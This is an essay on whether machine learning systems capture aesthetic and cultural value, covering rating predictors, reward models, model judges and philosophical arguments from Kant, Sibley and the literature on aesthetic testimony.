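# Whether Machine Learning Systems Capture Aesthetic and Cultural Value, and the Case for Human Evaluators

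## What it could mean for a machine to capture aesthetic value

Computational aesthetics, the study of beauty and taste through calculation, is older than modern artificial intelligence. In 1933 the mathematician George Birkhoff proposed that an object's aesthetic measure equals its order divided by its complexity, M = O/C. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from that formula to today's neural networks, which researchers train on large collections of images that people have rated.

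Software now recommends songs, scores photographs, and grades and writes short stories. People often ask whether it "captures" human taste, but the question is ambiguous because a system could match people's ratings without being able to give a sensible reason for any of them. The question also arises in AI safety, where researchers try to make the aims of AI systems match human values. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, asks whether that task includes aesthetic values as well as moral ones.

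### Liking a thing and judging it beautiful

Immanuel Kant's *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) gives the classic account of the difference between liking and aesthetic judgement. Kant writes that someone who calls canary wine agreeable will accept the correction that it is agreeable *to him*. He thinks it would be folly to quarrel when one person finds violet soft and lovely and another finds it faded. But he thinks it ridiculous to say that a building, a poem or the dress somebody has on is beautiful "for me". A person who calls the dress beautiful asks everyone else to find it so, and thinks less of their taste if they do not.

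Kant says that the speaker demands this agreement rather than predicting it from past agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) contrasts beauty with food. A good cook knows what will please a normal palate, and there is no further standard by which most palates could be wrong. Beauty has such a standard, or at least people talk and argue as if it did, so the majority can be mistaken about it. An aesthetic judgement in this sense is a verdict that something is beautiful, graceful, dull and so on, and it claims more than "I like it". An average rating of 8 out of 10 shows how much people liked a picture and is at best evidence that the picture is beautiful.

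Some experimental philosophers doubt that ordinary people claim correctness for their aesthetic judgments. Cova and Pain (2012) asked participants directly whether such judgments can be correct and took the answers as evidence against the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that questionnaire answers are a poor guide to practice, since people who say taste is relative still argue about music as though somebody were right. That reply seems fair for arguments over music, but it helps less with rating scales, because a person who rates a photograph "7" may be reporting pleasure or judging its merit, and the number is the same either way. A photograph of a cake illustrates the problem, since people tend to separate craving from aesthetic appreciation but AI ratings may not, as *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026)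 suggests.

A more hopeful view is that beauty is a real feature of things, which a model might detect directly. *Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) compared the internal representations of models that had learned from different data and different media. These representations were more alike for aesthetic images than for unaesthetic ones, and Rusnak infers that the form of beautiful images has a basis beyond social convention. But models that learn from human pictures and captions could also converge because people photograph and describe beautiful things in similar ways. Rusnak accepts that culture helps shape the representations, so convergence alone is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

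### Aesthetic, artistic and cultural value

Aesthetic value is how a thing strikes those who attend to it, whether the thing is a photograph, a sunset or a mathematical proof. In a photograph of a couple at a wedding in Aceh, Indonesia, the bride wears a violet kebaya (a fitted blouse), a cloth woven with gold thread and a tall headdress. A viewer who knows nothing about Aceh can still see how the gold stands out against the violet and how the two figures balance.

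The photograph can also have more or less artistic value, which is what it achieves as a work. It might show the stiffness of the ceremony and the couple's nerves at once, or it might repeat a common studio pose. Hamilton makes much the same distinction in *Aesthetic and Artistic Verdicts*, where aesthetic verdicts reflect what people take pleasure in and artistic verdicts reflect achievement.

Philosophers dispute whether artistic value is separate from a work's other values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Art* sets out the two main positions. For Louise Hanson, artistic value is how good something is as art, and aesthetic, moral, cognitive and political values all contribute to it. She compares looking for a separate artistic value to touring a university's libraries and departments and then asking where the university is. Dominic Lopes argues that no distinctively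 artistic value exists. Art can give moral insight, he says, but so can other things, and what remains is a work's aesthetic value as a thing of its kind, for instance as a portrait. On either view, a judge has to know what kind of work it is looking at, and a score computed from colour and composition alone leaves that out.

Cultural value is the worth and meaning that a work or image has for a community because of its history, practices and symbols. The headdress in the photograph marks the bride as Acehnese, and her family would notice if it were the wrong one. The white dress of a European wedding also has such a history, though it isn't visible in the cloth and people who grew up with the custom may not think of the dress as having one. According to Fashioning Faith, a Wake Forest University website, Queen Victoria's choice of white helped make it the Western standard, and Britain's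 colonial expansion then carried the custom abroad.

Image classifiers once failed at the much simpler task of recognising what a picture shows. *Design AI so that it's fair* (Zou and Schiebinger, 2018) reports that vision algorithms labelled a photograph of an American bride in white "bride" and "wedding", but one of a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume". It attributes this partly to the training data, since more than 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, the standard collection, came from the United States and 3% from China and India together. Newer systems can do better, but not consistently. In *Zero-Shot Captioning for Cultural Heritage* (2026), one model's caption for an Acehnese wedding picture mentions "elaborate red and gold ceremonial costumes", while a model that the researchers adapted to the task names the groom's outfit and the bride's headdress. Even then, a model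 can name a garment without knowing what it means to the people who wear it. One answer in *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025) focused on where to find patterns like those of an Indonesian sarong and left out the garment's symbolic importance.

### Four senses of "capture"

Philosophically, the weakest claim is that a system captures taste if it can predict how people will respond. This is a hard task, but systems have become good at it. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) reports a system whose error in predicting a person's image ratings was smaller than the drift in that person's own ratings over time. Other people's predictions were less accurate than the system's, partly because they leaned towards their own taste.

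Capturing aesthetic value can also mean making things that people value. A program did this in 1966, when it generated pictures in the style of Piet Mondrian, the Dutch painter of grids, and the public found them more pleasing than the real canvases. The philosopher Emanuele Arielli recalls the case in the proceedings of the European Society for Aesthetics (2021). Few people would conclude that the program understood painting, since it varied a style that Mondrian had already worked out. Arielli adds that art deals mainly in meaning and in symbolic and cultural value, which a copy of the formal pattern does not supply.

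A stronger claim is that a system judges work for good reasons. Such a system would call a photograph stale because its pose is stale, and would change its verdict if the pose were fresh. Agreement with human scores cannot establish this. Luo and colleagues point out that a model may match human ratings on new data without explaining how perception, emotion and memory enter into the human judgement. They add that if the model also writes out its reasons, someone has to check separately whether those reasons reflect its actual computation. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* describes a model that avoided culturally sensitive suggestions, as a well-informed adviser might, but did so by default, having failed to recognise what was in the picture.

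The strongest claim is that the system appreciates the work, meaning that it has some experience of it. Kant held that a judgement of taste rests on felt pleasure, so on his view a system that feels nothing does not make one, however good its verdicts are.

A hypothetical system shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a company trains a network on 100,000 ratings of wedding photographs, each on a ten-point scale. On new photographs, its predictions fall within 0.3 points of the mean human rating on average. Engineers then find that nearly all its accuracy comes from detecting soft backgrounds and warm evening light. They show it two pictures of the same Acehnese bride, one in an Acehnese headdress and one in a Balinese headdress, and it scores both 7.4. The raters, few of whom have been to Indonesia, also give both pictures about 7.4.

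The system made no mistake as a predictor, but as a judge of the picture it missed what a guest at the wedding would see at once. Better engineering would not fix this as long as accuracy means agreement with those raters. If the company used the score to pick the best of a thousand generated pictures, the system might also succeed at producing pictures for an audience like the raters. Even then, there would be no reason to think that it enjoys the pictures.

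### How models learn from human verdicts

The simplest method uses people's ratings of images. Early programs relied instead on rules of composition, such as placing the subject a third of the way across the frame, and on the programmers' own sense of what looked good. *Artificial Aesthetics* (Manovich and Arielli, 2021) describes how developers later had large numbers of people rate many images and trained a neural network to reproduce the ratings. The resulting model, called an aesthetic score predictor, predicts the rating people would give an image for beauty or quality.

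What such a model learns depends on the label. Luo and colleagues give the example of a 2004 study whose labels recorded whether a professional or a home user had taken each photograph, not whether anyone found it beautiful. They also warn that averages can hide disagreement. A picture that four raters all score 5 has the same mean as one that two raters score 1 and two score 9.

Many people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to put a number on either. Developers therefore collect preference data, records of which of two outputs people chose, and use them to train a reward model, which gives any single output a score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If output A has score rA and output B has score rB, then

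P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(-1) is about 0.37 and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and a score by itself does not measure an amount of beauty.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. The scores start out more or less arbitrary, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If people chose A over B, the optimiser raises A's score relative to B's, and by more if the model had predicted B.

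The formula places every output on a single scale. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with probability 0.73. Each pair's scores differ by about 1, so A and C differ by about 2, and the formula predicts that A beats C with probability 0.88, whatever people think of A and C. It also gives the same result for a crowd in which everyone leans slightly towards A and a crowd in which 73% love A and 27% cannot stand it. Developers use the score to rank outputs or to train a generator to produce higher-scoring ones, so any information lost in the score also affects what the generator makes, especially unusual images.

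### Model judges and the measurement of agreement

Manovich and Arielli expected "artificial judgment" systems that would evaluate a new piece of music or a garment without asking anyone. Language models now do this on request. A model judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare outputs in place of a human. Unlike a reward model, it does not need to be trained on preference data for the task, and it can write out reasons.

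To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers usually compare its verdicts with those of people. Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose a human reader calls 80 of 100 stories good and 20 bad, and a model judge calls every story good. They agree on 80 stories, although the judge has discriminated between none of them. Kappa corrects for this. It is a measure of agreement between raters that subtracts the agreement to be expected by chance:

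kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, given how often the judge and the reader each say "good". Observed agreement is also 0.8, so kappa is 0. If the judge instead calls 80 stories good and 20 bad, and 70 of its "good" verdicts and 10 of its "bad" ones match the reader's, observed agreement is still 0.8, but chance agreement falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is then 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

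Something like the judge that likes everything appears in *CuRe* (2025), a study of how image generators depict less-documented cultures. The study includes a generated picture of a Korean harvest festival. A human rater objected that the clothing was wrong and that the buildings looked Chinese. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model since superseded, described a woman in a hanbok, the traditional Korean dress, and gave the picture a 5. It also gave a 5 to a plate of jollof rice and to a portrait of the Nigerian musician Femi Kuti. Three examples are too few to establish the judge's overall reliability, but they show the kind of error that a kappa calculated against raters from the relevant culture would reveal. The same judge might score very well against raters who could not tell a hanbok from a Chinese robe.

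### Where humans evaluate

A human evaluator is a person whose judgment of an output is used to train or test a system, or to select or approve the output. These four uses differ in how much one person's judgment counts. In training, raters supply thousands of scores and choices, so one dissenting rating barely changes the average.

In testing, people examine what a finished system produces, and the result depends heavily on what the testers ask them. In one test, 242 participants mistook pictures by a Princeton student's Chinese landscape painting program for human work more than half the time. Arielli observes in the European Society for Aesthetics proceedings that being human-like is not in itself an aesthetic merit, so such a test does not show whether the paintings were good.

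Selection happens after generation, when somebody chooses among the outputs. Manovich and Arielli note that when a smartphone-based system completed Schubert's "Unfinished" Symphony in 2019, a composer picked the best of the melodies it generated. Listeners who admired the result were also admiring the composer's judgment. A selector can only choose from the available outputs, whereas someone who approves work before release, such as an editor or a curator, can reject all of it and can be asked afterwards to defend the decision.

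## Predicting what people find beautiful

Predicting how people will rate a picture is the weakest sense in which software could capture taste. It is also the easiest to test, because researchers can withhold some ratings from the program and compare them with its predictions.

### How an aesthetic score predictor works

Most aesthetic score predictors have two parts. An image encoder, which is a neural network, turns a picture into a long list of numbers called a vector. A regression, which is a formula fitted to data, then turns the vector into a predicted rating. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which developers have used to filter large image collections, has this design.

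Developers usually start with an encoder already trained for another task, such as recognising objects. Its early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and its later layers respond to larger patterns such as a face or a shoreline. The encoder would produce similar vectors for two photographs of sunsets over water even if few of their pixels matched.

Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, describe the regression in detail. They used 900 photographs, each with a mean beauty rating from 100 to 110 people. Some of the vectors were extremely long, so the researchers compressed these to 5,830 numbers with a method that roughly preserves the distances between pictures. They then gave each number a weight and added up the results:

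predicted rating = w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + w5830x5830

Here the x's are the numbers in one picture's vector, and the w's are weights that stay the same for every picture. On the rating scale, 0 is the average photograph and 1 is one standard deviation above it. If a vector had only two numbers, 0.5 and 1.2, and the weights were 2 and -0.5, the prediction would be 1.0 - 0.6 = 0.4, somewhat better than average. Few of the numbers in a real vector stand for anything a person could name.

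With 5,830 weights and only 900 photographs, many sets of weights would reproduce the known ratings perfectly and still fail on a new picture. The researchers therefore used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To test the predictions, the researchers left out one photograph, fitted the weights to the other 899, predicted the missing rating, and repeated this for every photograph.

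Older programs used properties that researchers listed by hand, such as colour and texture. *SpiderNets* (2025) reports that such properties explain about 20% of the variance in how pleasant or unpleasant people find images, while the best features learned by neural networks explain 73% to 87% of the variance in emotional and aesthetic ratings. The higher figures exclude variance due to disagreement among raters, so the comparison is rough. *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (2023) compared twelve sets of artworks and photographs and found that how well image features could predict the ratings varied widely from set to set.

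### Mean ratings, personal taste and expert opinion

The same encoder can be used to predict a group's mean rating, one person's taste, or experts' opinions. Suppose the public gives a blurred street photograph a mean rating of 4 out of 10, a panel of photography editors gives it 8, and a viewer named Ana gives it 2. More public ratings would make the estimate of the public's mean more precise, but they would not bring the prediction closer to the editors' rating or Ana's.

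To predict Ana's ratings, developers need some ratings from her, and she will probably get tired after giving a few hundred. They can work with that few by first training a network on the group's mean ratings and then adjusting it to hers.

Expert opinion is harder to collect, because someone has to choose the experts and persuade them to rate many pictures. An easier proxy is whether a professional took the picture, although professionals also take dull photographs. Luo and colleagues discuss a 2004 study that used this proxy, in which the researchers turned their classifiers' output into an overall quality indicator that they could compare with human ratings.

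### Vision networks that have no feelings

Prediction works best for the group mean. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested how well 180 networks predicted people's ratings of how pleasant, arousing and beautiful images were. They used the same 900 photographs and a second set of more than 500 images that included art and faces. The purely visual networks had learned tasks such as object recognition, and none had been trained on human feelings.

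The researchers needed a fair standard of success, because even the group mean is somewhat noisy. They split the raters into halves many times and measured how well the two halves agreed, which gave a reliability. Their score is then

explainable variance explained = (correlation of predictions with mean ratings)² / (reliability)²

For beauty in the main set, the object-recognition networks' predictions had an average correlation of 0.746 with the mean ratings, and the reliability was 0.989, so the score is 0.746²/0.989², or about 57%. The best purely visual network reached 73% across all the ratings. CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match images with captions, reached 87%, though its training captions probably included phrases like "a beautiful sunset".

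Training made a large difference. Networks with random weights did worse than their trained counterparts in every comparison, and the deepest layers usually gave the best predictions. This suggests that colour and contrast alone do not explain the results, and that learning what kinds of thing appear in pictures helps.

Individuals were much less predictable than the group. When the researchers fitted a separate regression to each person, the correlation for beauty averaged 0.43 and ranged from -0.08 to 0.67. People whose ratings differed most from the group's were the hardest to predict. Some of them may have unusual taste and others may have clicked carelessly, but the correlation doesn't show which.

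Art was the least predictable category in the second set, with an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.88 for faces. People also disagreed more about art, so part of the gap comes from the raters rather than the networks.

Conwell and colleagues infer that perception may shape feelings more than many psychological theories suggest. They call the networks "affectless", but the regression added to them reflects human feeling because its weights come from human ratings. The result shows that a network's description of a picture contains enough information to predict a typical response, though the response might still have other causes. For example, a network can detect that a photograph shows a beach, but people may like beaches because they associate them with holidays.

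### Language models and the average viewer

A language model that accepts images can rate a photograph when asked, without any regression. Yoshia Abe, Tatsuya Daikoku and Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo compared such ratings with people's in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*. 511 Japanese speakers each rated the beauty of 18 photographs, from a set of 347, on a scale of 1 to 9. At least 12 people rated each photograph. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were leading models in June 2025 but have since been superseded.

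The researchers compared each person's rating of a photograph with other ratings of the same photograph. The mean human rating was closest, followed by the models' ratings and then those of other individuals. A model therefore predicted a person's rating better than a randomly chosen other person did.

That is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose three people rate a photograph 4, 6 and 8. Their ratings differ from one another by 2.67 points on average, but from their mean, 6, by only 1.33, because it lies in the middle. A machine that predicted 7 without any information about the three people would be off by 1.67 on average, which is still closer than the typical other person. The models in the study also had no information about the individual raters, so they could only do well by approximating the average.

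They approximated it fairly closely but were too generous. The researchers put the excess at about 1.3 to 1.4 points. The line they fitted was

mean AI rating = 0.97 × mean human rating + 1.36

which gives 6.2 for a photograph that people rate 5, so the gap is slightly smaller in the middle of the scale. A constant excess does not affect which photographs come out on top, and a developer could subtract it. It would matter to someone who kept every photograph with a score above 6.

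The study also covered emotions. For both people and models, higher beauty ratings went with more joy and satisfaction and less disgust and disappointment. The models' ratings also linked beauty strongly to awe, but people's ratings showed no such link. The researchers suggest that the models' ratings may reflect the aesthetics literature, where writers often discuss awe and beauty together, whereas the participants may have associated awe with fear.

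People and models differed most clearly in the bodily sensations they associated with beauty. In people, beauty was associated with sensations in the upper abdomen and not significantly with those in any other part of the body. The models' reports showed no positive association with the upper abdomen, and many linked beauty to weaker sensations in the hands and feet. The researchers propose that people seldom describe such inner sensations precisely, so text contains too little information about them for a model to learn the pattern.

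There are other explanations. People clicked on a drawing of a body, whereas the models gave numbers for seven named parts, so the two groups did slightly different tasks. The researchers also point out that the published principles Anthropic has used to train Claude favour answers that do not imply having a body. A language model has no body, so its answers can at most be guesses about what a person would report. The models guessed poorly even though they predicted beauty ratings well, so a system can predict the rating without predicting the rest of a person's response.

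### Predicting one person's ratings

*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, by the same three researchers, describes a system that does use information about the individual. Thirty people in their twenties, 25 of them men, each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The researchers set aside 45 of each person's ratings for testing.

Each participant then typed answers to a language model's 35 questions about subjects they liked in pictures, images that had given them goosebumps, and their tastes in general. A model used the interview and photographs whose ratings it had predicted badly to write descriptions of image properties that might matter to that person. Another model scored how well each description fitted each photograph. A statistical model then combined these scores with the prediction of an ordinary image network, which the researchers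 had trained on the group's average ratings and then adjusted to the person.

The system's average error was 0.549 points, about one step on the rating scale, compared with 0.561 for the image network alone. The difference is statistically significant but small, a mean improvement of 2.3%, so most of the accuracy came from the network and the person's past ratings. The improvement was larger for photographs that people gave the top rating, averaging 21%, but there were only 59 such ratings.

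Removing the interview raised the system's error from 0.549 to 0.552. The researchers describe the interview as crucial because, without it, the system had no significant advantage over the network. But they do not report directly testing the difference between the system's errors with and without the interview, and it seems too small to support much of a claim about interviews.

Other people made the least accurate predictions. Participants studied 255 of another person's ratings and a summary of that person's interview, then guessed the remaining 45 ratings. Five participants guessed for each of 30 people. The system and the plain image network each beat the best of the five guessers for 22 of the 30 people. GPT-5, working from 12 example ratings, did so for 16, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 5.

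The guessers may well have been biased towards their own taste, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers correlated each guesser's error (guess minus true rating) with the difference in taste (guesser's own rating minus true rating). The true rating is subtracted in both, so the two tend to correlate. Someone who guessed 3 for every photograph would usually show the same "bias", because the guess would be too low whenever the target loved a picture and too high whenever the target hated it.

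The researchers had the participants rate the 45 test photographs again after more than two weeks to measure how much their ratings drifted. The drift exceeded the system's error, so the researchers conclude that an AI system may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self does.

Random error in people's ratings makes this less surprising. Suppose a person's taste has not changed, and each rating equals that taste plus a random error from mood or inattention. A predictor that matched the taste exactly would still miss the first rating by the error in that rating. The second rating differs from the first because both contain errors, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the average gap is √2, or about 1.4, times as large. A predictor can therefore match someone's taste imperfectly and still come closer to the first rating than the person's second rating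 does.

### Sibley's thesis

The success of these predictors seems to conflict with an argument in aesthetics. Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) distinguishes remarks that anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can make from remarks that require taste. Anyone can see that a vase is thin, pale and curved, but it takes some perceptiveness to see that it is delicate. Sibley argues that no list of non-aesthetic features is logically sufficient for an aesthetic term to apply. Someone told that a vase is thin, pale and curved, with no sharp angles, cannot conclude that it is graceful, because it might be insipid. Non-aesthetic features can only rule a term out, as when a picture painted entirely in pale grey cannot be garish.

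In *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic* (2001), Sibley argues that nobody can confirm an aesthetic judgement mechanically or by appeal to rules. He is concerned with judgements that use words like "graceful" and "balanced", which he distinguishes from purely evaluative verdicts. A beauty score lies somewhere between these two kinds of judgement, but a developer could just as well train a predictor on ratings of gracefulness.

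Such a predictor looks like a counterexample. Its input is pixel values, which are plainly non-aesthetic, and a cut-off on its output would supply the missing condition, such as that a vase is graceful if the predictor scores it above 7.

Sibley's claim is about logic, so greater accuracy would not make this a refutation. Someone who works through the formula, gets 8, and denies that the vase is graceful may be wrong, but she has not contradicted herself as she would by calling a man a married bachelor. Sibley also accepted that aesthetic features depend on non-aesthetic ones, so if two photographs match in every visible detail, one cannot look graceful and the other clumsy. Some function from pixels to gracefulness must therefore exist, but it might only be an enormous table listing a verdict for every possible picture, which would not ordinarily be called a rule for being graceful.

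A trained predictor does more than a table of stored ratings, since it can also predict ratings for new pictures. This counts against the view that taste is too irregular to calculate, and to some extent against Sibley's further claim that no generalisations link plain features to aesthetic ones even when other things are equal. But the generalisations that networks find can be quite narrow. When Conwell and colleagues fitted a regression to beauty ratings of faces and applied it to the main set of photographs, the average correlation was only 0.06. A regression for landscapes did much better on landscapes from the other set, with a correlation of about 0.46.

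Two experiments bear on the separate question of whether anyone could state the rules. In the 2024 study, Conwell and colleagues had software write a caption for each photograph and then predicted beauty from the caption alone. The captions explained 39% to 60% of the explainable variance, depending on the software, compared with 83% for the image features. In the personalised study, the system's error was 0.598 at best when it used written descriptions of image properties without the image network, and 0.561 when it used the network alone.

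Neither experiment is decisive. The captions were short and generated automatically, better software narrowed the gap, and a good writer might narrow it further. Some of the words may also have been aesthetic ones, and any success due to them would not count against Sibley. *Aesthetic Appraisal* argues that aesthetic terms can often define one another, although no descriptive properties are sufficient for applying them. Still, the results fit the view that judgements of beauty depend on visible features without following rules that anyone can state.

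The score predictor also does not remove the need for taste that Sibley described. A colour-blind person can sort red tiles from green ones with an instrument that people with normal vision have calibrated. A score predictor can similarly help someone with no eye for photographs, but only after other people have looked at the pictures and rated them.

### When accurate predictions disagree

Suppose models could predict each person's ratings perfectly. One correctly predicts that Ana will give a blurred street photograph a 2, and another that her friend Ben will give it a 9. Ana and Ben can still argue about whether the photograph is good, and neither prediction gives them a reason that could settle the argument. If a third model correctly predicted a public mean of 4, they would learn only that the average rating is closer to Ana's than to Ben's.

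For Kant, a person who calls something beautiful demands that others agree. A predicted rating is only a forecast of somebody's pleasure, so it is not a judgment of beauty in his sense. Whether a system without feelings could judge at all is a separate question.

Ana might also change her mind. Two weeks later she looks again, notices a figure in the blur that makes sense of the composition, and gives the photograph a 7. A retest would record a five-point change, just as it would if she were just in a better mood. A model that had predicted the original 2 would still count as correct.

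## Whether aesthetic judgement requires experience

A forecast of Ana's rating is not a judgement of beauty, but a system might also make judgements of its own. A language model that someone asks about her blurred street photograph may answer that it is beautiful, without mentioning what Ana or anyone else would think. A long-standing view in aesthetics implies that this answer is not an aesthetic judgement, and that it would not be one even if the model were always right. The argument runs as follows:

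1. An aesthetic judgement must rest on the judge's own experience of the object.
2. Present AI systems have no such experience.
3. So present AI systems make no aesthetic judgements, however accurate their outputs.

The conclusion follows only if "experience" means the same thing in both premises. Experiencing a photograph can mean looking at it rather than hearing about it, and a model that receives the pixels does something similar. It can also mean feeling something, such as pleasure, on seeing the photograph. The second premise is plausible mainly in this latter sense, so the first premise has to hold in that sense too.

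### Felt pleasure and acquaintance

Kant defended the first premise in the demanding sense, since he held that a judgement of taste rests on felt pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on aesthetic judgement, this pleasure differs from the pleasure of eating because it is directed at how a thing appears. It is also "disinterested", meaning it neither comes from a desire nor produces one by itself. For example, a collector's pleasure that a painting will fetch a good price is not disinterested.

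Kant also thought that the pleasure consists in a harmonious free play between imagination and understanding. Since he assumed that everyone has these two powers, he could explain how one person's pleasure might support a demand on everyone else. The encyclopedia entry calls this theory controversial and not particularly plausible, but someone can reject it and still hold that taste rests on pleasure.

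Kant concluded that neither votes nor proofs can establish beauty. If a man does not find a poem beautiful, a hundred people praising it will not make him agree inwardly, and he cannot deduce its beauty from any principle. An aesthetic score predictor relies on both methods Kant rejected, since it starts from many people's ratings and extends them to new pictures by a formula.

In 1980, the British philosopher Richard Wollheim stated a related requirement, which he called the acquaintance principle. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), it holds that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that people can pass them to one another only within very narrow limits. Read literally, the principle would forbid anyone to judge a painting from a good photograph. Errol Lord suggests that the judge needs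 acquaintance only with the particular aesthetic property, such as the exact gracefulness of a vase, which a photograph can show. Conceptual art poses another problem because a description may be enough to convey the idea behind a work. Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* argues that such works do not refute the principle.

Wollheim's principle does not mention pleasure, so it does not easily rule out aesthetic judgement by machines. A model that processes an image is not relying on another person's report of it. To exclude the model, a defender of the principle would have to say that it is acquainted with the pixels but not with the gracefulness, because acquaintance with gracefulness involves being struck by it. The principle would then require a felt response, though not exactly the pleasure Kant described.

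Gorodeisky (2019) defends Kant's side in *The Authority of Pleasure*. She holds that good art merits a certain pleasure and that evaluating art consists in feeling it, though she does not think the pleasure makes the art good. She also thinks this pleasure responds to reasons. If someone enjoys Henry James's *The Ambassadors* because its sentences carry so much meaning, that fact both explains and justifies his pleasure, whereas the hero's resemblance to his uncle could only explain it. On this account, a system that praised James's sentences without enjoying them would have the reasons but lack the response they justify.

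Gorodeisky notes, as part of her evidence, that it sounds odd to call a painting beautiful and add that there are no reasons to enjoy it. This suggests that beauty gives people a reason for enjoyment. But a viewer might recognise a reason to enjoy a painting without enjoying it, just as a doctor can correctly say that there is reason to take a medicine without taking it herself. Gorodeisky offers her observations as support for the view, not as proof. She also quotes Noël Carroll and Dominic Lopes, who disagree with her and hold that appreciation is only contingently connected with liking or pleasure.

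### Learning from critics

The first premise seems to conflict with ordinary life, where people come to believe a film is good because a critic they trust says so. Philosophers call this aesthetic testimony. Optimists think it can be a legitimate way to form an aesthetic judgement, which pessimists deny. The dispute is about bare verdicts, where the critic says the film is good without giving reasons.

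Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, takes an example from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*. Miss Beevor has encouraged Cordelia, a studious violinist with no real talent, to believe she is a genius. An expert, Fechter, then says that Cordelia has no musical ear. Fileva argues that a reasonable person in Miss Beevor's place would change her mind simply because Fechter is better qualified to judge. This seems right, but it raises a difficulty for the first premise, because Miss Beevor went wrong by relying on her own ear.

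Some pessimists reply that testimony cannot provide aesthetic knowledge at all. Robert Hopkins takes a more moderate position, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony. He thinks that testimony can often make such knowledge available, but that a further norm forbids people to form beliefs on that basis. He considers several candidates for the norm without settling on one. On his view, Miss Beevor might break the norm by believing Fechter, even though her belief would be true.

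Aaron Meskin sees no need for a special rule about aesthetic testimony. He thinks it is often unreliable because snobbery makes people insincere and poor education makes them incompetent, but that in principle it could be as good as testimony about anything else. Rebecca Wallbank thinks the problem is that listeners cannot tell which critics are reliable. If a critic's verdicts agree with a listener's own, that is good evidence that they share a taste, but not that either is right.

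A model has no social standing to protect, so it would not praise an opera to impress people, but it could learn the same bias from the ratings of people who did. Wallbank's problem is harder to avoid, because developers can measure precisely how often a model agrees with a panel without knowing whether the panel has good taste.

The cases of testimony seem to refute the first premise as it stands, since a person can apparently reach a justified aesthetic belief about a film she has not seen. The argument also draws on an old comparison with food, which has to be tasted to be judged. Meskin and Robson (2015), in *Taste and Acquaintance*, question how far this appealing comparison supports the argument.

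But someone who gives up the original premise can still defend a weaker one, that a judge must have had some aesthetic experience, though not necessarily of the object in question. Malcolm Budd says that understanding "this is green" may require some experience of green, but not of the particular thing's shade, and he thinks "this is beautiful" works the same way. Someone who has been moved by other films therefore understands a critic who says a film they haven't seen is beautiful. A system that has never been moved by anything would lack even this general experience, so the weaker premise would still exclude it.

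The weaker premise can also be challenged. The colour-blind person who sorts tiles with an instrument may only partly understand the word "red", but he can still know that a tile is red without having seen the colour as other people do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic judgement suggests another way to weaken the premise. It accepts that people sometimes judge by induction or on authority, and adds that these judgements rely indirectly on other judgements that come from felt responses. When people judge on authority, those responses are somebody else's. If somebody else's responses are enough, a score predictor might also count as making aesthetic judgements, because its weights come from thousands of human responses. Much therefore depends on whether the judge must have felt something at some time.

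The disagreement is partly about what a judgement is. Meskin holds that aesthetic judgements are statements that attribute aesthetic properties to things, and that they need no special state of mind. On his view, the difficult question is whether a language model believes or asserts anything when it produces the sentence "this is graceful". But treating judgements as beliefs does not refute the pessimists, since Hopkins treats them as beliefs and is still a pessimist. Other philosophers use "judgement" to mean appreciation, which is roughly experiencing something's qualities as worthwhile. The first premise is then close to true by definition, and optimists have no reason to deny it. But it is also less interesting, since it does not show that machines cannot form correct beliefs about beauty.

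### Why people want to judge for themselves

An optimist still has to explain why it seems wrong to settle an argument about a film by looking up its average score. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, C. Thi Nguyen imagines two friends who disagree about the animated film *Paprika*. One points out that 83% of the critics on a review website liked it. Nguyen's explanation of what is wrong with this holds even if the critics are reliable.

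Nguyen first separates acquaintance from autonomy, which is the use of one's own abilities to reach a verdict. He imagines a museum visitor, Brandon, who always rents the audio tour. Brandon looks only at the paintings and details it mentions, and accepts its verdict once he can see the qualities for himself. Kate forms careful opinions of the many films she sees, but sometimes declares a new one boring without seeing it because the studio's earlier films were. Brandon has acquaintance but little autonomy, while Kate reaches her own verdict on the new film without acquaintance. Nguyen would accept what Brandon says about a Van Gogh and reject what Kate says about the new film, yet he thinks Kate has a much richer aesthetic life.

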